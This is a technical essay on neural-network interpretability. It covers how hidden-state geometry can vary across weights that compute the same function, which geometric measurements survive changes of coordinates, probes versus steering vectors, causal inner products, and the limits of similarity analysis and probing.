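A network has inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ and two hidden neurons that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and keeps the rest. Its hidden state is $(\max(0,x_1),\,\max(0,x_2))$, and its output is the sum of these two numbers. We double the first neuron's input weight and halve its output weight.

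| Input | Hidden state before | Hidden state after | Output before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| P = (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 1 |
| Q = (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| R = (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 2 |

At first, R has a cosine of 0.71 with both P and Q. After one doubling, its cosine is 0.89 with P and 0.45 with Q, and after four more doublings these are 0.9995 and 0.03. Anyone who looked only at the hidden states would conclude that the network treats R as a kind of P, although P and Q contribute equally to the output throughout.

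In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every way the hidden states of a two-layer linear network can vary while its outputs on the training task stay the same. Such a network computes $W_2W_1x$, where $W_1x$ is the hidden state. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ leaves the output unchanged. If the training task doesn't use some directions of the input, the hidden state can also carry information about them, provided $W_2$ cancels any interference.

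In one example, Braun and colleagues studied a network that learned where items belonged in a hierarchy. They found weights that solved this task perfectly while the items' hidden states formed the outline of an elephant. They also fitted a linear decoder to the hidden states, then moved the weights at random through the set of perfect solutions. The decoder soon stopped working, although the network's output never changed.

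They did something similar with a ReLU network that classified handwritten digits. They optimised its weights until the hidden states for 1,024 images together resembled a picture of two elephants, while keeping the predicted digit the same for every training image. This condition is weaker than equal outputs, because the probabilities could still change. However, changes that preserve the function exactly also produced hidden states whose similarities had little to do with the images' digits.

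### Three operations on neurons

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, extend the analysis to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. They catalogue ways to change the weights without changing the function, and prove that all of these affect the hidden states through three operations and their reverses:

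- **Scaling** multiplies a neuron's activity and divides its output weight by the same factor, as in the ReLU example.
- **Duplication** replaces a neuron with several copies that share its output weight.
- **Addition** inserts new neurons that have no output weight, or whose contributions cancel.

Scaling by any positive factor requires ReLU or a similar function, while duplication and the simplest kinds of addition work with any.

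To see what these do to the geometry, we can write the dot product between the hidden states for inputs $i$ and $j$ as a sum over distinct neurons:

$$h_i\cdot h_j = \sum_n \gamma_n\,a_n(i)\,a_n(j)$$

Here $a_n(i)$ is the activity of neuron $n$ on input $i$ at some standard scale. Scaling can set each weight $\gamma_n$ to any positive number, duplication can multiply it by a whole number, and addition puts new terms into the sum. Some terms are essential, because computing the function requires those neurons in some form. The rest are auxiliary and can be as large as we like.

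Theiss and colleagues illustrate this with XOR, the task of deciding whether two inputs, each +1 or −1, have different signs. They trained two-neuron ReLU networks from 1,000 random starting points, and 296 of them learned the task. The solutions fell into six types and two families. The neurons in one family respond only to the difference between the inputs, and those in the other only to their sum. After a rescaling, one network from each family is

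$$f_{\text{diff}} = 2\max(0,\,x_2-x_1) - \max(0,\,x_2-x_1+2) + 1$$

$$f_{\text{sum}} = \max(0,\,x_1+x_2+2) - 2\max(0,\,x_1+x_2) - 1$$

Both networks give 1 when the signs differ and −1 when they match, but they are different functions because at (0,0) the difference network gives −1 and the sum network gives 1.

We now add a third neuron to the difference network. It computes $5\max(0,\,x_1+x_2+2)$, a scaled-up copy of a neuron from the sum network, and has an output weight of zero. The table lists the dot product of the hidden states for each pair of inputs.

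| Pair of inputs | Difference network | Difference network with added neuron | Sum network |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1,−1) and (1,−1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1,−1) and (−1,1) | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| (−1,−1) and (1,1) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| (1,−1) and (−1,1) | 0 | 100 | 4 |
| (1,−1) and (1,1) | 0 | 200 | 8 |
| (−1,1) and (1,1) | 8 | 208 | 8 |

Representational similarity analysis compares two systems by correlating columns like these. The first two columns have a correlation of 0.01, although their networks compute exactly the same function. The last two have a correlation of 0.999, although their networks compute different functions. This is a double dissociation, meaning that either the function or the geometry can change while the other stays the same or nearly the same.

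Theiss and colleagues prove that as a ReLU network computing a given function gets wider, the range of possible correlations between its representational similarities and a fixed set of reference similarities grows until it reaches limits that don't depend on the function. The limits are −1 and 1 if the test inputs are linearly independent, or nearly so in a sense the paper makes precise. Inputs usually meet this condition when they have more dimensions than there are test items, as with images. For 50 images, 1,224 neurons beyond the minimum are enough to reach these limits. Neuroscientists use such correlations to compare networks with brain recordings, so a high score could in principle come from a network that computes something unrelated.

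### Similar geometry with different outputs

Conversely, models with the same hidden states and different outputs are easy to construct. If we change only the weights after a hidden layer, that layer's states stay identical, and the outputs can become anything those states allow. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) note in their survey of comparison methods, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, that models with different outputs must have different hidden states at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference.

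Training a student only to match its teacher's geometry can therefore fail to reproduce the teacher's outputs. In an experiment from *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026), a student trained this way reached a hidden-layer similarity score of 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. It still chose the same top answer as the teacher only half the time, and the KL divergence between them was 6.18. A student trained on the teacher's logits almost always agreed with the teacher, with a divergence of 0.0007. This is weaker evidence than the XOR networks, because a score of 0.79 still allows substantial differences in the hidden states. But researchers commonly use scores of this size to claim that two models represent something in the same way.

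In the XOR example, a match of 0.999 was misleading because the added neuron dominated the dot products but had no output weight, while the two neurons that determined the output barely affected the correlation. Similarity measures usually weight the parts of a hidden state by their magnitude, which can be only weakly related to how much later layers use them.

### What can restore a unique geometry

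These examples show which networks could exist, but training may rarely produce them. If training is more likely to produce some weights than others with the same outputs, the geometry may be much less arbitrary than the examples suggest.

One possible preference is for small weights. In the ReLU example, the first neuron's input and output weights are both 1, so their squares sum to 2. After the doubling, the weights are 2 and 0.5, and their squares sum to 4.25. Minimising the sum of squares therefore fixes each neuron's scale. It also removes neurons with no output weight, since their input weights increase the sum without affecting the output. Duplicates can remain, but at the scale that minimises the sum, a neuron and its copies contribute the same total to the dot products however many copies there are.

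Theiss and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, all the smallest-weight versions of a network have the same dot products, whatever their width. Each feature then counts in proportion to its contribution to the function. All six XOR solutions meet the conditions. Choosing the smallest weights gives a unique geometry for each function, so it wouldn't make the difference and sum networks alike. In linear networks, Braun and colleagues found that minimising the weights gives one geometry, while minimising the hidden states together with the output weights generally gives another. So a function has a unique geometry only once we have chosen what to minimise.

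Robustness to noise in the weights could supply a reason for that choice. Noise in an output weight has a larger effect if the neuron's activity is large, and noise in an input weight has a larger effect if the output weight is large. For a linear network with suitably scaled noise, Braun and colleagues derive

$$\text{expected error} = \frac{1}{2P}\left(\|H\|^2 + \|W_2\|^2 + c\right)$$

where $P$ is the number of training inputs, $\|H\|^2$ is the sum of the squares of all hidden activities, $\|W_2\|^2$ is the same for the output weights, and $c$ is a constant. The solutions with the lowest expected error are exactly those that minimise the hidden states and output weights together, and their dot products depend only on the training data. In the hierarchy task, items close together in the hierarchy then had similar hidden states, and the elephant was no longer possible.

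Requiring a linear network to be robust to noise in its inputs, or to perform well on new data, restricts the function it computes but leaves its hidden geometry nearly free. Simulations with ReLU networks on handwritten digits gave broadly similar results. Scaling neurons, duplicating them or adding neurons whose outputs aren't used didn't affect the error on new images, but made it rise faster when the researchers added noise to the weights. Duplication did less harm than the other two changes because the noise partly averages out across copies.

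It is an open question whether language models are close to such a minimum. Weight decay, a standard penalty on squared weights, pushes training towards one. But the theorems describe exact minima, and real training balances the penalty against the prediction loss and stops before reaching one.

Some evidence suggests that training narrows the possibilities as networks grow. Nielsen and colleagues trained networks to classify points in a plane, using 20 random starting points at each of five widths from 16 to 256 neurons per layer. Wider networks had more similar final hidden states and closer outputs by the log-probability measure. This is consistent with the result that wider networks have more freedom, because that result covers all possible weights, not only those that training finds. But that freedom makes width alone a poor explanation for agreement between models. Some researchers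 argue that large models trained on broad data must converge because harder tasks have fewer solutions. Theiss and colleagues answer that models usually grow along with their tasks, so the number of possible solutions need not shrink. The convergence would then have to come from which of those solutions training finds.

### A definition that restores one direction

The dissociation between outputs and geometry depends partly on how we define similarity. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) defines it by what a predictor can extract when restricted to a chosen family of maps, such as linear ones. Two sets of hidden states are representationally similar if maps in that family can reconstruct each set from the other. They are functionally similar for a task if a predictor from the family can extract the same useful information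 from either set.

With these definitions, representational similarity implies functional similarity for every task whose answer depends only on the input. If a map $s$ turns the first model's hidden states into the second's, then any predictor $g$ that works on the second model also works on the first when applied after $s$, as long as the family of allowed maps contains such combinations. Functional similarity does not imply representational similarity, because two models can keep the same information about the task and different information about everything else.

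Almudévar and Ortega compared representational and functional similarity in 58 image classifiers, with 12,459 comparisons between layers. They tested functional similarity by feeding one network's hidden states through a small trained map into the later layers of another, then doing the same in the opposite direction. As representational similarity approached 1, the chance that both combinations kept at least 95% of the original accuracy approached 100%. Many pairs with low representational similarity also passed this test. The study compared only networks of the same broad type and included no transformers.

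This theorem is compatible with the double dissociation because it concerns what a newly trained predictor could do with the hidden states, not whether the two models' own outputs agree. Two networks with identical hidden layers and opposite output weights are functionally similar in this sense, yet they give different answers every time. The definition suits questions about whether information is available, but to explain behaviour we also need to know what the later layers do with that information.

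### From small networks to transformers

The exact results on hidden layers cover two-layer linear networks and nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. Even for these networks, Theiss and colleagues don't claim that their catalogue of function-preserving changes is complete, and it leaves out changes that involve several layers at once.

A transformer contains many small networks of this kind, since each feed-forward update has a hidden layer. If the update uses ReLU, we can double one neuron's activity and halve its output weights as before. This changes the activities inside the update but not the vector it adds to the residual stream, so the hidden states between layers stay the same. To reshape the residual stream, we would have to adjust every layer that reads from it or adds to it, and the rescaling before each layer restricts which adjustments preserve the output. Attention heads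 can also be changed internally without changing their output. How much a transformer's geometry can vary without affecting its output therefore depends on which vectors we measure, and the theorems about small networks don't establish the amount.

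## Which geometric measurements are well defined

Two models can produce the same outputs even if the distances and angles between their hidden states differ, so a cosine may reflect what a model computes or only the coordinates its weights happen to use. Yao, Li and Liu argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that anyone who makes a claim about representations has to state which changes of coordinates only redescribe the same representation. A researcher who reports that two concepts lie at right angles treats rotations as redescriptions, because they preserve right angles, but not uneven stretches, which can change them.

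On this view, a complete claim also names an object (such as a direction or a subspace), the procedure that extracts it from the hidden states, and the property the object is supposed to have. When we redescribe the hidden states, the object must change with them, but the property must stay the same. A claim is stronger if it holds under more kinds of redescription, but fewer measurements can then support it.

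### What survives a change of coordinates

An affine map replaces every hidden state $h$ with $Ah+t$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix and $t$ is a fixed vector. It can rotate, stretch, shear and shift the hidden states, but it preserves straight lines, parallels and midpoints, as do the linear maps between models with the same outputs. A similarity allows only rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform scaling, so it also preserves angles and ratios of distances. An isometry does not allow scaling, so it also preserves distances.

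| Widest family that preserves the measurement | Measurements |
|---|---|
| Affine maps | Rank (the number of independent directions in which the states vary), whether one span contains another, canonical correlation |
| Similarities | Cosine between two directions, effective rank, estimates of intrinsic dimension, which states are nearest neighbours |
| Isometries | Distance between states, norm of a difference, strength of a steering vector |

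The tenfold stretch of the weekday circle shows why rank and effective rank belong in different rows. The states vary in two directions before and after the stretch, so their rank stays at 2. One common version of effective rank is $(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)^2/(\lambda_1^2+\lambda_2^2)$, where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the variances along the two main directions. It falls from 2 for the circle to 1.02 for the ellipse, so the same model seems to use two dimensions before the stretch and barely more than one after it.

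Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on a curved surface, which is one for the circle. A smooth, reversible change of coordinates doesn't alter the true value, but a stretch changes the ratios of distances between neighbouring points that researchers use to estimate it. Shifting all the hidden states by the same amount changes the cosine of the angle between two of them, because that angle has its vertex at the origin, though it doesn't change the angle between two directions. Subtracting the average hidden state first removes the effect of the shift.

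Measuring the strength of a steering vector requires a fixed scale, since a vector of length 4 is a large push if the hidden states have length 10 and a small one if they have length 100. Yao and colleagues compare the conventions of several steering methods. Contrastive activation addition gives the vectors for different behaviours the same length, but doesn't adjust for the growth of hidden states from layer to layer. Activation addition keeps whatever length the example prompts produce, so the same coefficient can give pushes of different sizes in the two methods. Inference-time intervention multiplies a unit vector by the standard deviation of the hidden states along its direction, so the push keeps its relative size if all the states are scaled by the same factor.

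### Two keys at any angle

If we can change a model's weights so that a measurement changes but no output does, the measurement describes those weights and not the function they compute. The weights of an attention layer can be changed in this way. Counting only isometries as redescription is therefore too permissive, because it would make every measurement in the table acceptable, including any that describe only the weights.

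An attention head multiplies the hidden state at the current position by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query. It multiplies the hidden state at each position it can attend to by another matrix, $W_K$, to get a key. The dot product of the query and a key determines how much weight the key's position receives. If queries and keys have two coordinates, we can multiply the first coordinate of every query by 10 and the second by 0.1, and multiply the first coordinate of every key by 0.1 and the second by 10, without changing any of these dot products.

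| Version | Query | First key | Second key | Query-key products | Cosine between keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 3 and 1 | 0 |
| Rescaled | (20, 0.1) | (0.1, 10) | (0.1, −10) | 3 and 1 | −0.9998 |
| Rescaled the other way | (0.2, 10) | (10, 0.1) | (10, −0.1) | 3 and 1 | 0.9998 |

All three versions have the same attention weights and outputs, and other factors would give any cosine in between. More generally, replacing $W_Q$ with $\Lambda W_Q$ and $W_K$ with $\Lambda^{-\top}W_K$, for any invertible matrix $\Lambda$, leaves the product $W_Q^{\top}W_K$ unchanged. The two matrices affect the output only through this product, so *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) uses it to characterise heads.

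The rescaling doesn't change the residual stream. A head uses queries and keys only to set its attention weights, and it adds a weighted sum of other vectors to the stream. The rescaling leaves the weights unchanged, so the sum and every hidden state between layers also stay the same. The example is therefore no objection to measuring angles in the residual stream.

We can also make changes in other parts of the model. After the last layer, for example, we can multiply one coordinate's learned factor in the final rescaling by ten and divide that coordinate of every unembedding by ten. This reproduces the stretch from the weekday example in a real transformer, provided the model doesn't also use the unembeddings as its token embeddings. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) cautions that details such as layer normalisation rule out some of the changes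 that would work in an idealised transformer.

Many models use rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of coordinates in the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. The two coordinates in a pair must then have the same factor, so the example works only if its coordinates come from different pairs. Different pairs can still have different factors, so the cosine between keys remains arbitrary. *Your Query Is My Key* (Wang and Wang, 2026) characterises all such changes for standard transformers, including those with rotary encoding, and shows that they preserve outputs to machine precision.

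The choice of measurement can have practical effects. KeyDiff, a method for saving memory on long texts, discards tokens based on the cosine similarity of their keys. It could treat the two keys in the last row of the table as near duplicates, but not those in the first row, although the model computes the same function. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that KeyDiff works, only that these cosines explain why. They suggest a distance that does survive the rescaling:

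$$d(k_1,k_2)^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[(q\cdot(k_1-k_2))^2\big]$$

This is the average squared change in a query-key product when one key replaces the other. If the original queries are equally often (2,1) and (1,2), this average is 10 in all three versions.

Gradients also depend on how a model's weights are scaled. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) considers multiplying all of a head's query weights by a constant and dividing its key weights by the same constant. This doesn't change the model's function, but it makes the gradients for one set of weights larger and those for the other smaller, so it can change a ranking of heads by gradient size.

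### Why a probe is not a steering vector

Dual steering relies on the difference between probes and steering vectors, although software stores both as one number per coordinate. A steering vector is a displacement from one hidden state to another. A probe assigns a reading to every hidden state, and the states that share a reading form a flat surface, parallel to the surfaces for other readings. If we multiply all hidden states by $A$, a displacement $v$ becomes $Av$, while a probe $w$ has to become $A^{-\top}w$ to give the same readings.

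A probe therefore shows where the surfaces are, but not in which direction to cross them. Yao and colleagues prove that no rule can turn probes into displacements consistently under every invertible change of coordinates, except the useless rule that turns every probe into the zero displacement. In two dimensions, consider the probe $(0,1)$, which reads the second coordinate. Stretching the first coordinate leaves this probe unchanged, so it must also leave the matching displacement unchanged, and the displacement's first coordinate must be zero. Moving every state $(a,b)$ to $(a+b,\,b)$ also leaves the probe unchanged, but it turns a displacement $(0,c)$ into $(c,c)$, so $c$ must be zero too.

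An inner product, which is a rule for measuring lengths and angles, selects a vector at right angles to the surfaces on which a probe's output is constant. Researchers who add a probe's weights to a hidden state assume that the ordinary inner product is the right one. If they use only the probe's direction and set the length separately, they need to assume only that ordinary angles are meaningful.

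Probes and displacements can differ a good deal in practice. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes positive and negative examples of a behaviour overlapping considerably along the line between their averages, even though a linear classifier separates them fairly well. This can happen if the hidden states vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. Suppose two classes have averages of (1,1) and (−1,−1), and within each class the standard deviation is 10 for the first coordinate and 0.1 for the second. Along the line between the averages, the classes are 2.8 apart with a standard deviation of 7.1, so they overlap heavily. A good probe relies almost entirely on the second coordinate, where the averages are 20 standard deviations apart.

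One vector can also play two roles in the same study. Arditi and colleagues computed a vector for refusing requests, then added it to hidden states in one intervention and removed the component of hidden states along it in another. The vector's length affects the first intervention but not the second. Yao and colleagues argue that the two successes are evidence about different objects and don't combine into a single stronger claim.

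Copying a direction from one layer to another also assumes that the concept has the same direction in both. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compared the directions of 17 concepts in 29 models at the start and end of the layers where each concept forms. The cosine similarity between the two directions averaged 0.285, whereas estimation error alone would have given about 0.97.

### An inner product based on concepts

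In their 2023 paper on the linear representation hypothesis, Park and colleagues proposed a causal inner product for the final layer, which places the unembedding directions of any two causally separable concepts at right angles. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely whatever the value of the other. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable, because a word can't be changed into both languages at once.

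The motivation is partly that training leaves the inner product open, so some other principle has to select it. A causal inner product also turns a probe for one concept into a steering vector that leaves the log-odds for separable concepts alone. To find one, Park and colleagues assume that in a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the values of separable concepts are uncorrelated. They then use

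$$\langle u,v\rangle_C = u^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}(w)^{-1}\,v$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(w)$ is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings, with every token counted equally. An equivalent method is to rescale the unembeddings until they spread equally in all directions, which is called whitening, and then use the ordinary inner product. The result is the same after any affine change of the unembeddings, because the covariance matrix changes to compensate. The requirement of right angles doesn't determine the formula completely, though. With $d$ coordinates it leaves $d$ numbers free, and Park and colleagues set them all to one while acknowledging that they have no principle for the choice.

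Suppose the vocabulary is "king" (0,0), "queen" (1,0), "roi" (1,1) and "reine" (2,1). The gender direction is (1,0) and the language direction is (1,1), with an ordinary cosine of 0.71. The inverse covariance matrix is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -4\\ -4 & 8\end{pmatrix}$$

and the causal inner product of the two directions is zero. If we use the gender direction itself as a steering vector and add (1,0) to a hidden state, the logits of "queen" and "roi" both rise by 1 relative to "king". Multiplying the gender direction by the matrix gives (4,−4), or (1,−1) after rescaling. Adding this vector raises "queen" by 1 and leaves "roi" level with "king".

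Park and colleagues tested the idea on LLaMA-2 7B with 27 concepts, most of them changes of word form, each with between 4 and 63 word pairs. For every concept but one (a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats"), the word pairs lined up better than random word pairs with a direction computed from the concept's other pairs. The directions for most concepts were nearly at right angles to each other under the causal inner product, but those for related concepts, such as different verb forms, were not. The direction from French to Spanish separated hidden states from French and Spanish Wikipedia, but the gender direction did not. With the prompt "Long live the", steering towards female made "queen" the most likely next word and moved "king" out of the top five.

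The ordinary inner product also gave mostly right angles in LLaMA-2, which surprised the researchers, but it didn't in Gemma-2B, where the causal inner product still did. Whitening also mattered in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025), which trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each vector down into a few learned features, and found no meaningful features in the unembeddings without whitening. In *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, Xiong (2026) uses the causal inner product as the starting point for an account of how concepts include and overlap one another.

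### Right angles that whitening produces by itself

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) object that whitening can make almost everything almost orthogonal. If hidden states had at least as many coordinates as the vocabulary has tokens, whitening could make all the unembeddings exactly orthogonal. Made-up concepts would then show the same right angles as real ones. In their example, the vocabulary is the first six letters of the alphabet, and the concepts are nonsense categories called "bleggs" and "rubes".

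Real vocabularies are much larger than the number of coordinates, so the right angles are only approximate. But random vectors in many dimensions are also nearly orthogonal. With $d$ coordinates, their cosines average zero and have a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.016 for LLaMA-2's 4,096. Near-right angles are evidence of special structure only if their cosines are clearly closer to zero than those of random vectors.

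*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025), by Park and colleagues, extends an earlier approach to concepts with no opposite, such as being an animal. It covers more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3, and predicts that the vector for a category such as "animal" is at right angles to the difference between that vector and the one for a subcategory such as "mammal". Golechha and colleagues ran the paper's code on emotions and found that words for joy were nearly orthogonal to sadness, although they would be expected to point the opposite way. They found the same pattern with random lists of words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and with animal categories when the unembeddings were random and untrained.

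Lee and colleagues point out that the follow-up's comparison with random vectors doesn't answer the objection. The vector for "mammal" minus the vector for "animal" is nearly orthogonal to the vector for "animal", and replacing "animal" with a random vector $r$ destroys this relation. That would happen anyway, because if $r$ is orthogonal to the vector for "mammal" and equally long, the vector for "mammal" minus $r$ always has a cosine of −0.71 with $r$.

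The objection also weakens some of the 2023 evidence that seems to go beyond right angles. Random directions wouldn't produce larger inner products for related concepts, but shared words could. Even if whitening made all word vectors orthogonal to each other, the step from an English word to its French translation would have a cosine of −0.5 with the step from that French word to its German translation, because both steps include the French word. Park and colleagues found that English-to-French overlapped with the other language pairs that included French, and hardly at all with German-to-Spanish. They also found that the odds of "King" against "king" stay fixed under steering, but this is another case of near-orthogonality, since the change in those log-odds is the causal inner product of the two directions. Near-orthogonality is useful for steering whatever its cause, but the steering result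 isn't separate evidence about how the model organises concepts. The Wikipedia test is stronger evidence, because whitening the unembeddings doesn't guarantee that they will separate the hidden states of real French and Spanish texts.

A fair test would keep the amount of stretching that whitening applies but randomise its directions. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, did this for one use of the causal inner product, transferring concept directions between languages in 17 models. Real whitening beat a method without whitening in 50.3% of comparisons, and the randomised version did so in 51.0%. The real directions had no measurable advantage, but this is a weak test of the theory because neither kind of whitening helped much. They may also have confused the two kinds of vector. The concept vectors appear to be differences between hidden states. Under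 the theory, these should be multiplied by the square root of the covariance matrix, but the paper multiplies them by its inverse.

Another of its results fits the causal inner product better. In most of the models, concept vectors from hidden states lay more in directions where the unembeddings vary little than random vectors did. In the four models the paper tested, differences between unembeddings for the same kinds of concept lay more in high-variance directions than random vectors did. The formula predicts such a contrast, because multiplying an unembedding direction by the inverse covariance matrix shrinks its high-variance components most. But the contrast could have other explanations, and the paper doesn't test the formula directly.

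### The geometry of the model in hand

One reply to these difficulties is that training produces one particular set of weights, and the angles in that model are facts about it even if other weights would compute the same function. Yao and colleagues agree, but answer that these facts are about those weights and the procedure that produced them. Researchers have to show that the geometry is stable across random seeds and training runs before they attribute it to anything more general.

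A claim about the angles in one trained model is enough for some purposes. A probe that monitors a fixed model needs to work only on that model, so it doesn't matter whether another training run would have produced different angles. But a claim that language models in general represent two concepts at right angles needs evidence from other training runs.

Training may make ordinary angles stable. Jiang and colleagues argue that gradient descent can make independent concepts nearly orthogonal in ordinary geometry, although the training objective doesn't require this. That might explain why ordinary angles worked in LLaMA-2, but they didn't work in Gemma-2B. Even perfect stability wouldn't make the angles a property of the function the model computes, since training could favour some of the many equivalent sets of weights, as in the small networks.

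*Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026), a study of language models and brain recordings, compared hidden-state geometry across training runs. It trained ten copies of each of three models from different random starting weights, then correlated the tables of pairwise dissimilarities at each hidden layer for all 45 pairs of copies of each model. The outputs need to be compared too, because separate runs may not learn the same function. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured the KL divergence between the predictions of models that differed only in their random seed. The predictions converged early in training and then diverged sharply. Those of larger models later became more similar again, but those of smaller models did not. If two runs differ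 in both their angles and their predictions, the angles may differ because the models compute different functions rather than because the geometry is arbitrary.

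## What similarity measures and probes show

Even if a model's angles were stable from one training run to the next, we would still need to know how they relate to its behaviour. In most studies, researchers investigate this without changing anything inside the model. They record hidden states, then either compare the similarities among them with similarities measured elsewhere, or train a probe to predict a property from them. Both methods need little compute and work on large models, but their results are easy to overinterpret.

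### Comparing tables of similarities

Representational similarity analysis can compare two networks, as in the XOR example. It can also compare a model's hidden states with its answers to questions, even though the two have no coordinates in common. We calculate how similar every pair of items is within each system, then correlate the two lists of similarities.

Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, used this method to measure how much of a model's hidden-state geometry shows in its answers. They ran over 17.5 million trials on eight open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 5,000 common English nouns. In the forced-choice task, the model saw one noun with up to 16 others and picked the two most closely related to it. Each noun had 313 such trials, which together compared it with every other noun once. In the free-association task,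 the model named five words that a noun brought to mind, 126 times per noun.

Two nouns count as similar in behaviour if the model gives similar answers to both. Suppose it picks "wolf", "vet", "fur" and "leash" for "dog", and "vet", "fur", "mouse" and "milk" for "cat". Two of the four answers match, so the cosine between the two rows of counts is 0.5. If "piano" shares no answers with "dog", their cosine is 0. The researchers also gave less weight to answers that were frequent for all nouns. For the hidden states, they took the vector at the noun's position, subtracted the average over all nouns and computed the cosine for each pair. They repeated this at every layer and in four kinds of context, including ordinary web sentences and the instructions for each task.

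| Compared with a model's hidden-state similarities | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Hidden-state similarities averaged over the other seven models | 0.74 |
| The model's forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText, a set of word vectors trained on web text | 0.20 |
| The model's free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT, an older language model | 0.11 |

A correlation of 0.43 means that forced choices account for about 18% of the variation in hidden-state similarity, while the other models account for about 55%. The low figure for free association may reflect the task more than the model. Forced choice draws every answer from the same 5,000 nouns, but free answers can be any word, so even closely related nouns may share few answers.

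The correlation also depends on where and how we measure the hidden states. For forced choice, it averaged 0.35 when the nouns appeared in web sentences and 0.46 when they appeared in the task instructions. It peaked about 72% of the way through the network for web sentences and about 30% for the other contexts. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* that the choice of layer, tokenisation or similarity measure can also change the conclusions of comparisons between models and people.

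Schiekiera and colleagues then tested how much a model's answers improve predictions of its hidden-state similarities beyond what other models provide. They fitted a regression on 80% of the nouns and tested it on pairs of the remaining nouns. FastText, BERT and the other seven models together gave an $R^2$ of 0.569, and adding both kinds of behaviour raised it to 0.587. (The paper also reports a gain of 0.022 for forced choice alone, which doesn't quite fit the gain of 0.018 for both kinds together.) The gain was larger in some settings, reaching 0.159 for Gemma 2 9B with web sentences.

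Someone who sees only a model's answers can therefore estimate roughly which nouns it represents as similar, but could have got most of that estimate from other models. Answers can add little to a prediction of a model's hidden-state geometry even when they differ enough between models to identify which one produced them. A classifier that saw only the similarities between one noun's forced choices and those of other nouns picked the right model out of eight 99.96% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

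Schiekiera and colleagues call their evidence correlational. The training text could shape both the hidden states and the answers, as with the unused weekday circle. They suggest removing particular activations and checking whether the pattern of choices shifts as predicted.

### Readable but not necessarily used

A probe that predicts a property accurately may itself have learned much of the task, and the model may not use the information the probe detects.

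Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for the first problem. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a recurrent language model. They then assigned each word a random tag, which stayed the same in every context, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these tags. ELMo can't have learned the random tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on the random tags, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. Because the probe with a hidden layer did almost as well on random tags, its accuracy on parts of speech is much weaker evidence of how ELMo represents grammar than the linear probe's.

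The difference between the two scores, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4). They may have been more accurate on the first layer only because it makes the word easier to recognise.

A control is useful only if it preserves the shortcut that the probe might use. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, while the control always gives it the same random tag, so the control may be too unlike real language. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a more specific control. Its probes predict success or failure from hidden states, and could do well by recognising a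 token's position, because some positions succeed more often than others, so the control shuffles the labels only among hidden states at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher than their controls, by an average of 0.28 in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

Even a selective probe may detect information that isn't useful for the network's task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so that tense was useless for the task. Probes could still tell past from present with 78–83% accuracy, where chance is 50%, about as well as on networks trained with mixed tenses. Much of this information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. With random initial vectors, accuracy was only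 60–63%.

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) studied a similar gap in two-layer transformers trained on nested brackets such as "([{}])". To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent bracket still open. Probes could estimate how deeply nested a position was, but removing the directions they used had little or no effect on accuracy. But blocking attention to the matching open bracket lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points on pairs at least ten positions apart, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random attention link.

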